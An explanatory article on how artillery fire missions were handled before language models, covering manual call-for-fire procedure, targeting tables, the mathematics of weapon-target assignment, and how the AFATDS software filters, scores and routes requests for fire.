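# Automated weapon-target pairing and fire-mission routing before language models

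## The decisions in an artillery fire mission

Artillery crews usually cannot see their targets. Someone else finds the target, other people decide whether to attack it and with what, and the crew receives a direction, an elevation and a number of rounds. Armies call this indirect fire. A *fire mission* is the task of attacking one target this way, from the request to the last round. Decades before language models, armies had software for *weapon-target pairing*, which means choosing which available weapon engages which target, and for *fire-mission routing*, which means passing a request through headquarters to the unit that will fire. Each headquarters or terminal on the way is a *node*.

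Before software did the pairing and routing, people did the whole job by voice and on paper. The U.S. Army's public manuals describe that procedure in detail, from the observer's first radio message to the gun crew. The decisions people made in that procedure are the starting point for working out which ones they still made after the change, when they made them, and on what information.

### One fire mission by voice

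In an invented case that follows the U.S. Army's *FM 6-30*, a manual for artillery observers, a two-person observer party moves with an infantry platoon. The observer sees a truck stop behind a barn and soldiers lift a mortar off the back. The observer uses a map, a compass and binoculars to locate the truck, then radios a *call for fire* to a fire direction center, the cell that turns requests into orders for the guns.

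The call takes three short transmissions. In the first, the observer gives call signs and the kind of mission, here "adjust fire", which means the observer expects to correct the first rounds before all the guns shoot. The second gives the map reference. In the third, the observer describes the target and can request a particular shell. The center repeats each part back. If the radio is not secure, the center also challenges the observer with two letters, and the observer answers with another letter from a code table. The center treats an answer that takes longer than 20 seconds as suspect.

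At battalion, the fire direction officer decides how to attack the target. The observer then hears which battery will fire, any change to the request, how many rounds each gun will fire, and a target number. The battery's own fire direction center computes the gun settings, and a crew aims, loads and fires one howitzer. The observer watches where the shell lands and sends corrections in metres (left or right, add or drop) until the rounds land close enough to the target. The observer then calls for "fire for effect", and the guns fire together.

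The corrections are needed because an observer with only a map, compass and binoculars misplaces a target by about 500 metres on average, an accuracy the U.S. Army rated as no better than in the Second World War. Laser range finders and position-locating equipment cut that error considerably.

### Who decided what

That exchange contains six decisions, and they did not all belong to the same person.

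The observer had to judge whether the truck was an enemy military target, because nobody further back could see it. They had only a map reference and a few words of description. The Army therefore made the observer's team responsible for picking a lawful target. When a report comes from a radar or an intelligence source, staff officers check it. Under the U.S. Army's *Targeting* (2015), the intelligence officer checks the source's reliability and the reported time and place one last time, and the operations officer checks the rules of engagement, with a lawyer if necessary.

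Several people shared the decision whether a target was worth attacking at that moment. The commander of the infantry or tanks that the guns supported was supposed to settle part of it before the battle, including whether an observer should call for fire on a single vehicle or only on a platoon-sized formation. The fire direction officer then weighed each request against the other missions in hand. *Delivery of Fires*, a chapter of an Army manual from the years of TACFIRE, an early computer system for directing artillery, gives that officer four options: attack at once, wait until a current mission ends, pass the request to another center, or cancel it. The decision also depended on whether the officer was at battalion or battery level. A machine gun that seemed no threat to the brigade's mission at battalion might be critical to the battery supporting the company that was fighting it.

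The fire direction officer also chose the weapon and ammunition. An observer could request a particular unit, while a higher headquarters could name one. The officer considered which units were in range and ready, what ammunition they held, and what effect the commander wanted.

The route a call for fire took affected who chose the weapon. Each infantry company had a fire support officer who listened to every call and could give each observer more or less freedom. A well-trained observer might call any available mortar or artillery unit directly. Another might have one assigned unit and need permission for each mission that used a different one. A platoon leader standing in for an observer would normally send every call through the fire support officer's team, which chose the weapon. The U.S. Army described this last arrangement as the least responsive to the observer but the one that gave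 headquarters the most control, a tradeoff between speed and supervision that existed before computers were introduced.

*Clearance of fires* means confirming that an attack will not endanger friendly forces or break a restriction in the area. The U.S. Army's *Fire Support* (2011) makes the supported ground commander responsible for it. Shells that will land across a unit boundary need clearance from the unit on the other side, and the airspace needs clearing as well. Clearing each mission by radio is slow, so commanders draw *fire support coordination measures*, which are lines and areas on the map that permit, restrict or forbid fire. Beyond a coordinated fire line, for example, guns and mortars may fire without further coordination inside the boundaries of the headquarters that drew the line. A no-fire area around a scout team protects it from its own side's shells. A commander who draws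 a coordinated fire line is clearing fires before any targets are found, which is safe only while the map matches where the troops are.

The gun settings came from the battery's fire direction center, and the crew applied them.

The remaining decision was whether to fire or hold. Guns ordinarily fired when they were ready, unless the observer, who had the best view of the target, asked to choose the moment by including "at my command" in the call. The center then reported when the guns were ready and waited for the observer to say "fire". The command "check firing" stopped the guns immediately.

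### Tactical and technical fire direction

Artillery officers divide most of this work into *tactical* and *technical fire direction*. Tactical fire direction covers whether to attack, which unit fires, and with what, and it ends in a fire order. Technical fire direction turns that order into settings for each gun, based on muzzle velocity, propellant temperature, projectile weight, the positions of gun and target, and the weather.

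Technical fire direction has a right answer, so two competent people with the same inputs should reach the same settings. A second computer can check those settings, and an observer can see where the shell lands. Mistakes can kill friendly troops, but the calculation doesn't depend on anyone's priorities. By the TACFIRE period the Army had assigned the calculation to a computer at each battery, with a backup computer and manual methods to fall back on, and the officers who had previously done it gave up very little authority.

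Tactical fire direction requires judgment that ballistics does not. *Delivery of Fires* lists two questions the officer must ask about the observer's request: "Can the battalion give it to him? Should the battalion give it to him?" A computer with current data on range and ammunition can answer the first. The second depends on what the commander is trying to achieve, what else may turn up in the next hour, and how much ammunition should be kept for it. Two good officers with identical information could disagree about the answer. Software that answers the second question has to take somebody's preferences as an input, so automating tactical fire direction raises harder questions than automating ballistics.

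Some of the tactical work already consisted of looking up figures. Effects manuals gave the expected fraction of casualties or damage for each weapon against each kind of target, based on test firings, combat results and mathematical modeling. The Army considered the manuals too slow for battalions and batteries to use against targets that appeared without warning, and steered officers toward graphical scales with average values. Officers could also rely on experience. The figures in the manuals and on the scales were all averages, and *Delivery of Fires* cautions that no number of volleys guarantees the predicted damage.

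### The paper tables

Artillery, intelligence and operations officers had decided much of what should happen to the truck well before it stopped behind the barn. They had drafted three tables for the operation, and the commander had approved the resulting guidance.

The *high-payoff target list* ranks the types of target that the commander thinks the enemy must lose for the operation to succeed. Staff officers draw it up by war-gaming their plan against the enemy's likely moves. They start with what the enemy commander most needs and keep the items that their own plan requires them to remove and that they can find and hit. The list changes from one phase of the operation to the next.

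A report must meet *target selection standards* before anyone treats it as a target. These standards limit the report's location error and age, and can also cover the target's size and whether it is moving. The limits depend on the weapon. In a U.S. Army example, cannon need an enemy artillery battery located to within 150 metres, while attack aircraft need it located only to within 1 kilometre. The age limit is based on *dwell time*, which is how long that kind of target is expected to stay in one place. A report that fails to meet the standards is a suspected target, and someone must confirm it before an attack.

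The *attack guidance matrix* holds the commander's advance instructions on when to attack each type of target, with what, and to what effect. A letter gives the timing, where "A" means attack the target when someone finds it, and "P" means keep it for a planned attack or leave it on file. "I" means attack immediately, even if that means interrupting an attack already under way.

The U.S. Army's *The Targeting Process* (2010) prints a filled-in example of each table, for a phase in which the aim is to isolate an enemy unit. Enemy mortars have the top row in all three:

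| Table | Row for enemy mortars |
|---|---|
| High-payoff target list | Priority: 1. Category: fire support. Target: mortars |
| Target selection standards | Timeliness: 10 minutes. Accuracy: 100 metres |
| Attack guidance matrix | When: I (immediately). How: field artillery. Effect: destroy. Remarks: use search and attack teams in restricted areas |

Under these rows, the commander has already approved the answers to whether the truck's mortar is worth attacking now and whether to use artillery. The observer's equipment and the 100-metre standard then determine whether the mortar is attacked at once, without an officer weighing this particular truck. An observer with a map and compass, wrong by 500 metres on average, would usually fail to meet the standard, and on a strict reading the mortar would stay a suspected target until someone confirmed its position. An observer with a good laser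 range finder could get the same mortar attacked at once.

The tables could record fairly subtle judgments if someone had thought of them beforehand. *Target Value Analysis*, an appendix to a Cold War manual, describes a commander who wants to spare enemy command posts because their radio traffic is yielding good intelligence. The staff records this by changing the posts from "A" to "P". The same appendix advises using "I" for at most two categories of target, since giving every category the same priority would not rank them.

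U.S. Army manuals attach rough casualty figures to the terms "destroy" and "neutralize." Losing 30 percent of its strength normally puts a unit out of action for good, and losing 10 percent puts it out temporarily. In 2010, however, the Army conceded that the terms were subjective and told commanders to make sure their staffs understood them the same way. It added that the default values in fire support software made the problem worse. Its 2015 manual has staffs routinely translate the desired effects into those default values. The amount of damage a commander intends by "neutralize" may therefore differ from the value stored in the software.

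Some versions of the tables also paired weapons with targets. One sample in the U.S. Army manual of 2010 lists high-payoff targets along the top and weapons down the side. Each box gives the selection standards for that pair and the weapon's place in the order of choice. For example, a fires brigade (a formation of guns and rocket launchers) is the second choice against enemy field artillery if the target is a stationary battery, located to within 100 metres and seen in the past hour. When a report meets the criteria, staff notify the unit with that weapon. The manual states that high-payoff targets on a similar sheet, the delivery standards matrix, are "automatically engaged if they meet the criteria", though "automatically" here refers to people following a paper sheet. Commanders could also shorten the routing in advance. According to *Targeting, Target Acquisition, and the Military Decision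 Making Process*, a chapter of another Army manual, a sensor may pass high-payoff targets straight to a firing unit when the maneuver commander has authorized it.

TACFIRE had data fields for this kind of guidance. One held the zone whose requests should go to the front of the queue for the fire direction officer's review, another the high-payoff target types, and a third the priority ammunition. The maneuver commander would probably not know how to fill in these fields, so the artillery staff turned the commander's wishes into entries. The computer applied the entries without delay, and an officer could override them by hand in urgent cases.

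*Delivery of Fires* says that automation "does not change what we do but how we do it". This is fair for the questions on the officer's list, which stayed the same, but it omits a change in timing. An officer working by hand considered the commander's guidance anew with each request, while the computer kept applying whatever the staff had last entered. The chapter warns that when ammunition fails to arrive or new enemy units appear, earlier guidance can become "dangerously wrong", and that officers working manually are much less likely to overlook the need to revise it.

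The Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), which replaced TACFIRE, carries electronic versions of the same tables. Software could apply them because commanders had already written down part of their judgment as rules, with a rank for each target, a cut-off for each report and a weapon for each case.

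## The mathematics of matching weapons to targets

An attack guidance matrix lists a weapon for each type of target, but several targets can need the same weapon at once. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to practical decisions, took up this problem in the 1950s. *A Target Assignment Problem* (Manne, 1957) gave an early statement of it as a Yale University discussion paper, and the journal *Operations Research* published it the following year. It is now called the *weapon-target assignment problem*, and much of the later work on it concerns missile defense. A defender must decide how to use a limited stock of interceptors against incoming missiles, each headed for something worth protecting. An artillery headquarters with more targets than guns faces the same kind of choice.

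### The formula

Number the weapons from 1 to *m* and the targets from 1 to *n*, and let *i* stand for any weapon and *j* for any target. The problem uses three quantities:

- $V_j$ is the value of target *j*, a number for how much its destruction matters. In missile defense it is the value of whatever the incoming missile would hit.
- $p_{ij}$ is the probability that weapon *i* destroys target *j* when someone fires it at that target.
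- $x_{ij}$ is the choice itself: 1 if weapon *i* goes to target *j*, and 0 if it does not. Each weapon can go to one target at most.

The best plan is the set of choices that makes this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} V_j \prod_{i=1}^{m} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

The term $1-p_{ij}$ is the chance that target *j* survives weapon *i*. When $x_{ij}$ is 0, weapon *i* is aimed elsewhere and its factor becomes 1, so it doesn't affect the target's chance of survival. Multiplying these factors over all the weapons (∏) gives the chance that the target survives everything fired at it. Multiplying that chance by the target's value, then adding up over all the targets (∑), gives the total value expected to survive.

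The multiplication is correct only if the weapons hit or miss independently of one another. That is doubtful for artillery, because two batteries that fire at the same wrong map reference will probably both miss.

### Two weapons and two targets

Suppose a headquarters has two weapons and two targets, a rocket launcher worth 10 and a dug-in mortar worth 6. A guided missile destroys the launcher with probability 0.9 and the mortar with probability 0.8. A howitzer destroys the launcher with probability 0.8 but the mortar with probability 0.2. These numbers are invented.

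An obvious method, which planners call *greedy*, is to make the best single match first and then do the best with what is left. The missile is assigned to the launcher because that match removes 9 points of expected value, more than any other. The howitzer is then assigned to the mortar, where it removes slightly more expected value than it would as a second shot at the launcher. The expected surviving value is 10 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.8 = 5.8.

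Swapping the weapons leaves 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.2 = 3.2. The howitzer is nearly as good as the missile against the launcher, but only the missile is effective against the mortar. The greedy method did not find this assignment because it committed the missile before considering the mortar.

The table gives the expected surviving value for every plan that uses both weapons when the mortar is worth 1 instead of 6 and nothing else changes.

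| Plan | Mortar worth 6 | Mortar worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile at launcher, howitzer at mortar | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Howitzer at launcher, missile at mortar | **3.2** | 2.2 |
| Both at launcher | 6.2 | **1.2** |
| Both at mortar | 10.96 | 10.16 |

If the mortar is worth 1, or anything else below 2.25, the best plan fires both weapons at the launcher. Above 2.25, the best plan fires the missile at the mortar instead, even though the weapons, targets and probabilities are the same.

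An algorithm can find the best row of the table only after someone has supplied values such as the 6 and the 1. Test firings can in principle measure a kill probability, but not how many mortars a rocket launcher is worth, which depends on what the commander is trying to do. Whoever enters the values may therefore decide whether a target is attacked, perhaps without having thought about that target in particular.

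People also have to choose less visible numbers, such as the penalty for firing a weapon and the highest acceptable chance that a target survives. The basic formula gives no value to an unfired weapon, so the best plan fires everything that could do any good. Norkin's (2026) *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, written at an institute in Kyiv about defense against air attack, includes versions that subtract a penalty for each weapon fired. With the mortar worth 1, the howitzer's extra shot at the launcher removes only 0.8 points of expected value, so any penalty above 0.8 would keep the howitzer from firing. Norkin also allows a limit on the chance that a particular target survives, for targets that the defender must hit with near certainty.

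### One salvo or several

The formula describes a *static* problem, in which the planner knows every target and fires once, without planning for what follows. In the *dynamic* problem, the planner sees results between salvos or expects more targets later. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*, a summary of a U.S. Air Force captain's doctoral work, describes two forms of the dynamic problem. In "shoot-look-shoot", the defender fires, sees which missiles got through, and fires again. In the two-stage form, the defender must decide how many interceptors to keep for a second wave, knowing only probabilities about that wave.

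Looking between shots saves ammunition. Two rounds fired together, each with a 0.8 chance of a kill, destroy a target 96 percent of the time. Firing one, looking, and firing the other only after a miss gives the same 96 percent but uses 1.2 rounds on average. However, a defender facing a missile, or a battery firing at a truck that is about to drive away, may not have time to look.

### How hard the problem is

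Twenty weapons and twenty targets allow about 10²⁶ plans, too many to check one by one. That number isn't what makes the problem hard, since there are also enormous numbers of ways to match workers with jobs, and fast methods find the best one. Matching weapons to targets is just as easy if each target may receive only one weapon. It is also easy when all the weapons are identical, because using one early leaves an identical one for later, so the greedy method gives the best plan. Researchers had an exact method for this case by the end of the 1950s.

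In the general problem, the weapons differ and several can attack one target. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that this version is *NP-complete*, according to *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2003). Nobody knows a method that quickly solves every large case of an NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one such problem would yield fast methods for all of them.

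The difficulty appears even with two equally valuable targets and an assortment of weapons, each of which works as well against one target as against the other. The best plan divides the weapons so that the two targets' chances of survival are as equal as possible. That means splitting a list of numbers into two groups with nearly the same product, and there is no obvious way to do it except by trying combinations. nearly42's *Weapon-target assignment problem* (2013), a blog post, bases its hardness proof on a closely related problem.

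Designers of missile defenses therefore settled for *heuristics*, rules of thumb that usually give a good answer but don't guarantee the best one. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), from Bell Labs, gives NP-completeness as the reason for using them in software meant to defend the United States against ballistic missiles. According to a Naval Research Laboratory report on that work, the software first selects which assets to defend and then allocates weapons against the missiles aimed at those assets.

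A proof of NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, though, and exact solvers have become much better at ordinary ones. In 2003, Ahuja and colleagues wrote that no existing exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their methods solved cases of up to 80 by 80 exactly, and came very close to the best plan for 200 by 200 within a few seconds. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) reports a solver that scales to 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop and solves in seconds problems that used to take hours.

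From Manne's paper to Norkin's, researchers have used logarithms to turn the multiplication in the formula into addition. Manne credited the idea to George Dantzig, a founder of linear programming, the standard method for problems in which every relationship is a straight line. With logarithms, each weapon contributes a fixed number of points against a target, for example 1 point for a kill probability of 0.5 and 2 points for 0.75, and every point halves the target's chance of survival. This halving produces a curve, which the solver approximates with short straight lines. Norkin used this approach to allocate 65 weapons of three types among 14 targets in about 0.19 seconds on a laptop. The targets' chances of survival under this plan ranged from about 6 percent to 80 percent.

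For a battalion with a few dozen targets, computing time is no longer much of a reason to accept a rough answer, and the inputs are a larger problem.

### A program that learned its rule

Callero's Stanford doctoral thesis, *An Adaptive Command and Control System Utilizing Heuristic Learning Processes* (1967), addresses the dynamic problem in a nuclear war. Attacking missiles arrive over time, and an interceptor fired at an early one cannot be used against a later one. Callero thought that exact optimization was impossible because nobody could supply realistic probabilities for the rest of the attack, and that people could not keep up with events.

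Callero's program borrowed its approach from Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which scored board positions and adjusted its scoring with experience. In each short period of a simulated attack, it went through the possible allocations of interceptors and measured how much each would weaken the defense. It used 19 measures, such as the number of approach routes left uncovered, the number of launch sites left empty, and the value at risk from missiles that the defense would have no later chance to stop. It multiplied each measure by a weight, added up the results and picked the allocation with the lowest total.

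The program learned the weights through a training routine that compared its choice with a better one and, where the two differed, shifted the weights toward the better choice. At first the routine found the better choice itself by looking ahead in the attack, but the weights did not settle, so Callero supplied the right answers by hand. He also added measures when a run showed that the program was overlooking something, such as when it kept drawing on the sites that covered an approach route until only one interceptor was left. The finished rule therefore contained a good deal of Callero's judgment, although he never set the weights directly.

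In one test, 56 missiles attacked 17 targets and could destroy at most 160 points of value. A defense that simply fired at whatever came within reach lost 60 points. The trained program lost two targets, worth 20 points in total. One of them was attacked by nine missiles, and the program had only eight chances to intercept them. This is a good result, but the comparison was with a crude rule and the conditions were generous. The figures assume that every interceptor destroys what it engages, and results fluctuated when Callero let interceptors miss. He also designed both the training attacks and the test, on the same simulated map.

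In this design, people stayed in command by setting general strategy, such as which targets not to defend or which sites should hold fire. They also set the target values, which could change during a war. A missile base would be worth a lot until it had launched its missiles and much less afterward. A government that wanted to minimize deaths would give cities higher values than one that wanted to preserve its forces. Callero included an optional minimum value below which the program would not defend a target, and explained that it could represent a high-level policy of sacrificing some targets for the general good.

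### Why artillery might prefer ranked rules

Artillery requests often arrive one at a time. With only one target, the basic formula is useless, because each extra weapon lowers the target's chance of survival a little further and the best plan is to fire everything. A sensible answer requires either a penalty for each round fired or a forecast of the targets still to come. Callero thought nobody could supply such a forecast. An officer who keeps some rounds back for the next hour is also making a forecast, but does not have to express it as a probability distribution.

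The kill probabilities are also unreliable. Those for artillery are averages. Callero expected those for interceptors to vary with range, height and angle, and to rest on small samples because test firings are expensive. Suppose the howitzer's 0.8 against the launcher came from eight successes in ten trials. A 95 percent confidence interval for the true probability would run from about 0.44 to 0.97. If the true figure is below 0.54, the plan that seemed to leave only 3.2 is worse than the greedy one.

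Some designers made expert judgment part of the calculation. *Decision support system for fire support command and control* describes BATTLE, a program that recommended to the U.S. Marine Corps which weapons to use against which targets and could use reports from forward observers. According to *An expert system for a resource allocation problem*, BATTLE calculated each weapon's effectiveness through a network of factors that a specialist had built beforehand, rather than starting from a given table of kill probabilities. It then searched for a good overall plan.

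Officers also need to be able to predict what the software will do. With an optimizer, a new target can change the weapons assigned to all the others, and a small change in one value can remove a target from the plan, as happened to the mortar at 2.25. Officers would not be able to foresee this from the commander's ranking, since the launcher outranks the mortar whether the mortar is worth 6 or 1. A high-payoff target list puts targets in order, but the formula also requires how much more one target is worth than another, which is harder for a commander to provide.

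Callero later moved toward explicit rules. Callero, Gorlin and colleagues (1981), in *Toward an Expert Aid for Tactical Air Targeting*, favored building specialists' knowledge into a program for choosing air targets, partly because its users would need to work with it and change it easily. Shafer, Phillippi and colleagues (2002), in *Distributed Weapons Coordination Conceptual Framework*, wanted every unit in a missile defense to reach the same conclusion about which unit should shoot at which target, and to keep working alone if communications failed. Fixed rules make both easier, and the simplest scheme they mention gives each unit its own zone. Still, they expected methods that react to events to perform better.

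In the example, a rule that takes the most valuable target first and gives it the best available weapon produces the greedy plan, which leaves 5.8 points instead of 3.2. But the rule is predictable, so an officer can work through it by hand, see that it will use the missile on the launcher, and reserve the missile for the mortar before the rule is applied. AFATDS also ranks requests for fire, giving each a score from 0 to 100.

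## AFATDS: how the software ranks targets and picks a weapon

AFATDS scores each request for fire, uses the score to decide which weapons to consider, and then recommends a unit, a type of shell and a number of volleys. The fullest public account of this process is Hester and Mann's *Targeting via AFATDS* (1996), a four-page article in an Army magazine. Hester was writing procedures for the system at the Army's artillery school, and Mann had run the school's AFATDS training team. Both were plainly keen on the software, and their article describes what it was designed to do but reports no tests.

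### From FADAC to AFATDS

The U.S. Army first automated the calculation of gun settings, a problem that has a right answer. FADAC, the Field Artillery Digital Automatic Computer, entered service for this purpose in 1964. A Vietnam War veteran quoted in *From Vietnam to the future*, by the U.S. military news service DVIDS, remembered it as slower than two soldiers working by hand.

TACFIRE, the tactical fire direction system, also helped choose the firing unit and the ammunition. *TACFIRE* (Beverley, 1971) described the plan while the Army was still preparing to test the equipment. An observer would enter a request on a small device connected to a radio or telephone. A computer at battalion would work out the fire commands and display them next to the original request. The fire direction officer would review the commands, and an operator would throw a switch to send them to the battery's printer.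 Beverley expected the printed commands to reach the battery less than 10 seconds after the call for fire, which would have given the officer a few seconds at most to review them. He also expected the larger computer at division to plan an attack on 150 targets by 30 firing units in 15 minutes, a job that took several hours by hand.

The equipment took much longer to arrive than Beverley expected. Staats, who headed the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on TACFIRE's last development test in *Review of Army's Efforts To Develop TACFIRE* (1978). Raw test data showed that only 28 percent of the forward observers' digital transmissions succeeded, and the observers went back to voice when the digital link failed. Staats thought the technology was already out of date and recommended delaying full production. TACFIRE reached the field in the 1980s, and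 a later system, the initial fire support automation system (IFSAS), served as a stopgap until AFATDS was ready.

On TACFIRE and IFSAS, a request stopped at every node until an operator acted on it. This was slow, but it meant that a person handled each request at every headquarters on the route. Weaver's *Digital Sensor-to-Shooter Links* (1996), a short companion to Hester and Mann's article, presents AFATDS as a departure from that design because it let a commander choose which requests would stop, where, and why.

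AFATDS had its initial operational test in August 1995, and the Army approved production that December. Boutelle and Filak (1996) reported in *AFATDS* that tests showed the system processing missions in 10 to 50 percent of the time allowed by Army training standards, but they gave no details of those tests. Boutelle was the Army's project manager for the system, and Filak worked for a contractor.

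The first version did less than some of the publicity suggested, including Hester and Mann's statement that AFATDS could "fully automate fire mission processing". *AFATDS-The FA's Doorway to the Digital Battlefield* (Noble and Meisenzahl, 1995) listed 27 functions, of which Version 1 would fully automate only three. Two involved drawing up the order to fire, and the third was reporting a mission's status. Version 1 would only partly automate target processing and weapon analysis, and it left the gun settings to a separate computer at the battery.

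### What the filters reject

When a request arrives, AFATDS first compares it with filters that the staff set in advance. If the request fails any of them, AFATDS recommends denying it.

The *target decay time* is how long a type of target remains worth attacking after someone has found it. It is the electronic version of the dwell time that staffs used on paper. If the staff allows 10 minutes for mortars, a report of a mortar seen 15 minutes ago fails the check. The software doesn't estimate whether a particular mortar has moved, so a crew whose vehicle has broken down gets the same 10 minutes as one that is already packing up.

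The *duplication* filter checks for two reports of the same target. The staff enters a distance in metres, and AFATDS treats similar targets closer together than that as one. It processes the earlier request and recommends denying the later one. Suppose the distance is 200 metres and two observers on different hills each report a mortar, with map references 150 metres apart. The filter prevents a battery from firing twice at the same target if both observers saw the same mortar, but if there are two mortars, it recommends denying the request to fire on one of them. With the distance reduced to 100 metres, AFATDS would treat the reports as two targets even if there was only one mortar. The earlier request goes forward even when the later observer has a laser range finder and the earlier one has only a map and compass.

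A *build-up area* filter delays an attack until reports have identified a set number of targets within an area. Hester and Mann thought this would suit units that attack enemy artillery and would rather wait for a whole battery to be identified than fire at the first gun. The *exclusion* filter removes types of target that the commander does not want attacked.

The last filter applies the paper table of target selection standards, which limits the location error allowed for each kind of sensor. Staffs generally applied this filter to intelligence reports.

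The same tables let a commander mark some target types, such as a command post worth listening to, for the intelligence and electronic warfare officer instead of the guns. They also include the timing instructions from the attack guidance matrix.

### Scoring a request

AFATDS gives each request that passes the filters a *mission value* from 0 to 100, based on four criteria. The commander either ranks the criteria from 1 to 4 or gives each a weight from 0 to 100.

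- **On-call targets.** A target already in the fire plan can outrank one that someone has just spotted. A commander might want this to stop chance sightings from disrupting an attack that the unit has rehearsed.
- **Priority of fires.** The commander can prefer some observers or sensors to others, for example those with the company making the main attack.
- **Target areas of interest.** A target inside one of these areas, which the staff draws on the map, scores more.
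- **Target type.** This reflects how much the commander wants that kind of target destroyed.

Only the last criterion depends on what the target is. Priority of fires depends on who reported it, and the other two depend on where it is and whether planners had expected it.

The value for target type comes from two tables. One divides all targets into 13 broad categories and gives each a value from 0 to 100. The other has room for up to 96 specific types and gives a second value, also from 0 to 100, to those that the commander has named as high-payoff targets. Hester and Mann give the rule for combining them:

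- For a high-payoff target, add the category value to the type value and divide by two.
- For any other target, divide the category value by two.

Leaving a target type off the high-payoff list therefore has the same effect as listing it with a type value of zero. An unlisted target can get at most 50 points for its type, however highly the commander values its category. Adding the type to the list can raise its value by up to 50 points.

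### A tank and two trucks

Hester and Mann do not give the formula that combines the four criteria. The example below uses invented weights and values. It assumes a weighted average in which the on-call, priority and area criteria each count as 100 if the request meets them and 0 if not. It also assumes that the category value in the rule is the one for the target's own category.

The commander gives target type a weight of 50, priority of fires 20, areas of interest 20 and on-call targets 10. The category for tanks has a value of 80. Tanks are also on the high-payoff list with a type value of 90, so a tank's target value is (80 + 90) ÷ 2 = 85. Trucks belong to a category with a value of 40 and are not on the list, so a truck's target value is (40 + 0) ÷ 2 = 20.

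An observer with priority reports a tank inside an area of interest. The tank is not in the fire plan. Its mission value is:

$$0.5 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 0 = 82.5$$

The same tank scores 42.5 if the observer who reports it has no priority and it is outside every area of interest. A truck scores 10 under those conditions, but 50 if its observer has priority and it is inside an area of interest.

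| Request | From target type | From priority observer | From area of interest | Mission value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, both advantages | 42.5 | 20 | 20 | **82.5** |
| Truck, both advantages | 10 | 20 | 20 | **50** |
| Tank, neither | 42.5 | 0 | 0 | **42.5** |
| Truck, neither | 10 | 0 | 0 | **10** |

The truck in the second row ranks above the tank in the third, although the commander values tanks far more than trucks and has named only tanks as high-payoff targets. The commander might want this, since a truck on the road that the main attack will use could matter more than a tank on the far side of a hill, but it could also come as a surprise. If the weights are 70 for target type and 10 for each of the others, the tank ranks higher, with a score of 59.5 to the truck's 34. A staff officer choosing between the two sets of weights might not notice that they put these two targets in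 opposite order.

The scores determine the order in which AFATDS processes requests. Boutelle and Filak contrasted this with earlier systems, which handled requests in the order they arrived. The commander also sets a *cutoff value* for each kind of weapon, and AFATDS considers that weapon only for requests whose scores reach the cutoff. Aircraft and naval guns usually have higher cutoffs than artillery, and a request that scores too low for artillery can still go to mortars.

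With an artillery cutoff of 50, the truck that scores 50 qualifies for howitzer fire, but the tank that scores 42.5 does not. If planners had put that tank in the fire plan beforehand, it would have gained 10 points and qualified with 52.5.

It matters whether tanks outscore trucks by 5 points or 50, because AFATDS applies cutoffs to the scores and adds the four criteria together. Like the mathematical formula of the 1950s, AFATDS therefore needs more than a ranked list, but a staff officer can check any one of its scores by hand.

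Hester and Mann suggested setting the artillery cutoff by running a "dry" mission against an imaginary target. The operator chooses the least important type of target that the commander would still want artillery to attack, such as a platoon of medium tanks, and uses its score as the cutoff.

Under the assumed formula, the cutoff would depend on where the operator placed the imaginary tanks and who supposedly reported them. If the tanks in the dry mission are outside the area of interest and not reported by a priority observer, the cutoff is 42.5, and every later report of a tank reaches it. If they are inside the area and reported by a priority observer, the cutoff is 82.5. A real tank reported by a priority observer but outside the area would then score 62.5, and the software would not consider artillery for it. The operator would have made most tanks ineligible despite following the procedure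 correctly.

### Checking the map

AFATDS next compares the target's location with the fire support coordination measures and unit boundaries in its database. The staff can add a buffer around each line or area to allow for the spread of a weapon's effects, with a different width for each kind of weapon. With a 200-metre buffer, a target on the permitted side of a neighboring unit's boundary but only 150 metres from it counts as a violation.

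When AFATDS finds a violation, it alerts the operator and automatically sends a clearance request to the unit that set up the measure. The mission waits until that unit, whose soldiers or plans may be at risk, approves or denies it.

If there is no violation, the check produces no such request, even when the map is out of date. White's *TTP for Clearing Brigade Fires* (1996), in the same issue of the magazine, shows how out of date a headquarters map could be. White had trained brigades at the National Training Center in California, where units fight mock battles. Officers there most often cleared fires by looking at the situation map and pronouncing a spot clear if it had no sticker for a friendly unit. Poor clearance led to an average of seven simulated friendly-fire incidents per brigade visit. White concluded that "the maps are never accurate enough" and that somebody must check with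 the troops on the ground by radio.

White was writing about paper maps. AFATDS improves on them in some ways, since it checks every mission against every measure it holds and can share updates with other headquarters electronically. But if a scout team moves without reporting it, either kind of map will show the team in the wrong place. If nobody has drawn a no-fire area around the team, the coordination check has nothing to compare the target with. The check can establish that a mission breaks no recorded restriction, but clearance of fires is supposed to give more assurance than that.

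### Choosing the weapon and the ammunition

AFATDS also picks weapons using tables that people have filled in. A *system preference* table ranks artillery, mortars, naval guns and aircraft from 1 to 4 for each type of target. In Hester and Mann's examples, a commander prefers mortars to artillery against a heavy machine gun, but the reverse against an armored personnel carrier.

If the choice is artillery, another table ranks the firing platoons for each type of target. AFATDS also takes into account any unit the operator has specified, how many missions each unit already has, and which unit is next in line for one. It can also factor in distance from the target. Hester and Mann don't explain how the software weighs these factors against one another, such as whether a new mission goes to the preferred platoon if it already has three and the second choice has none.

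The *attack methods* table then lists a shell, a fuze and a number of volleys for each type of target. AFATDS uses the commander's method from this table if it should achieve the effect the commander asked for, which can be any percentage of destruction up to 100. If the commander asks for 30 percent, for example, and the software calculates that the two volleys listed in the table would destroy only 20 percent, it works out an attack from the armed services' effectiveness data instead.

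AFATDS then recommends a specific attack, such as two volleys from every gun in a battalion, using shells that scatter bomblets. Noble and Meisenzahl wrote that the sequence from ranking the target to forwarding the mission to a firing unit takes seconds.

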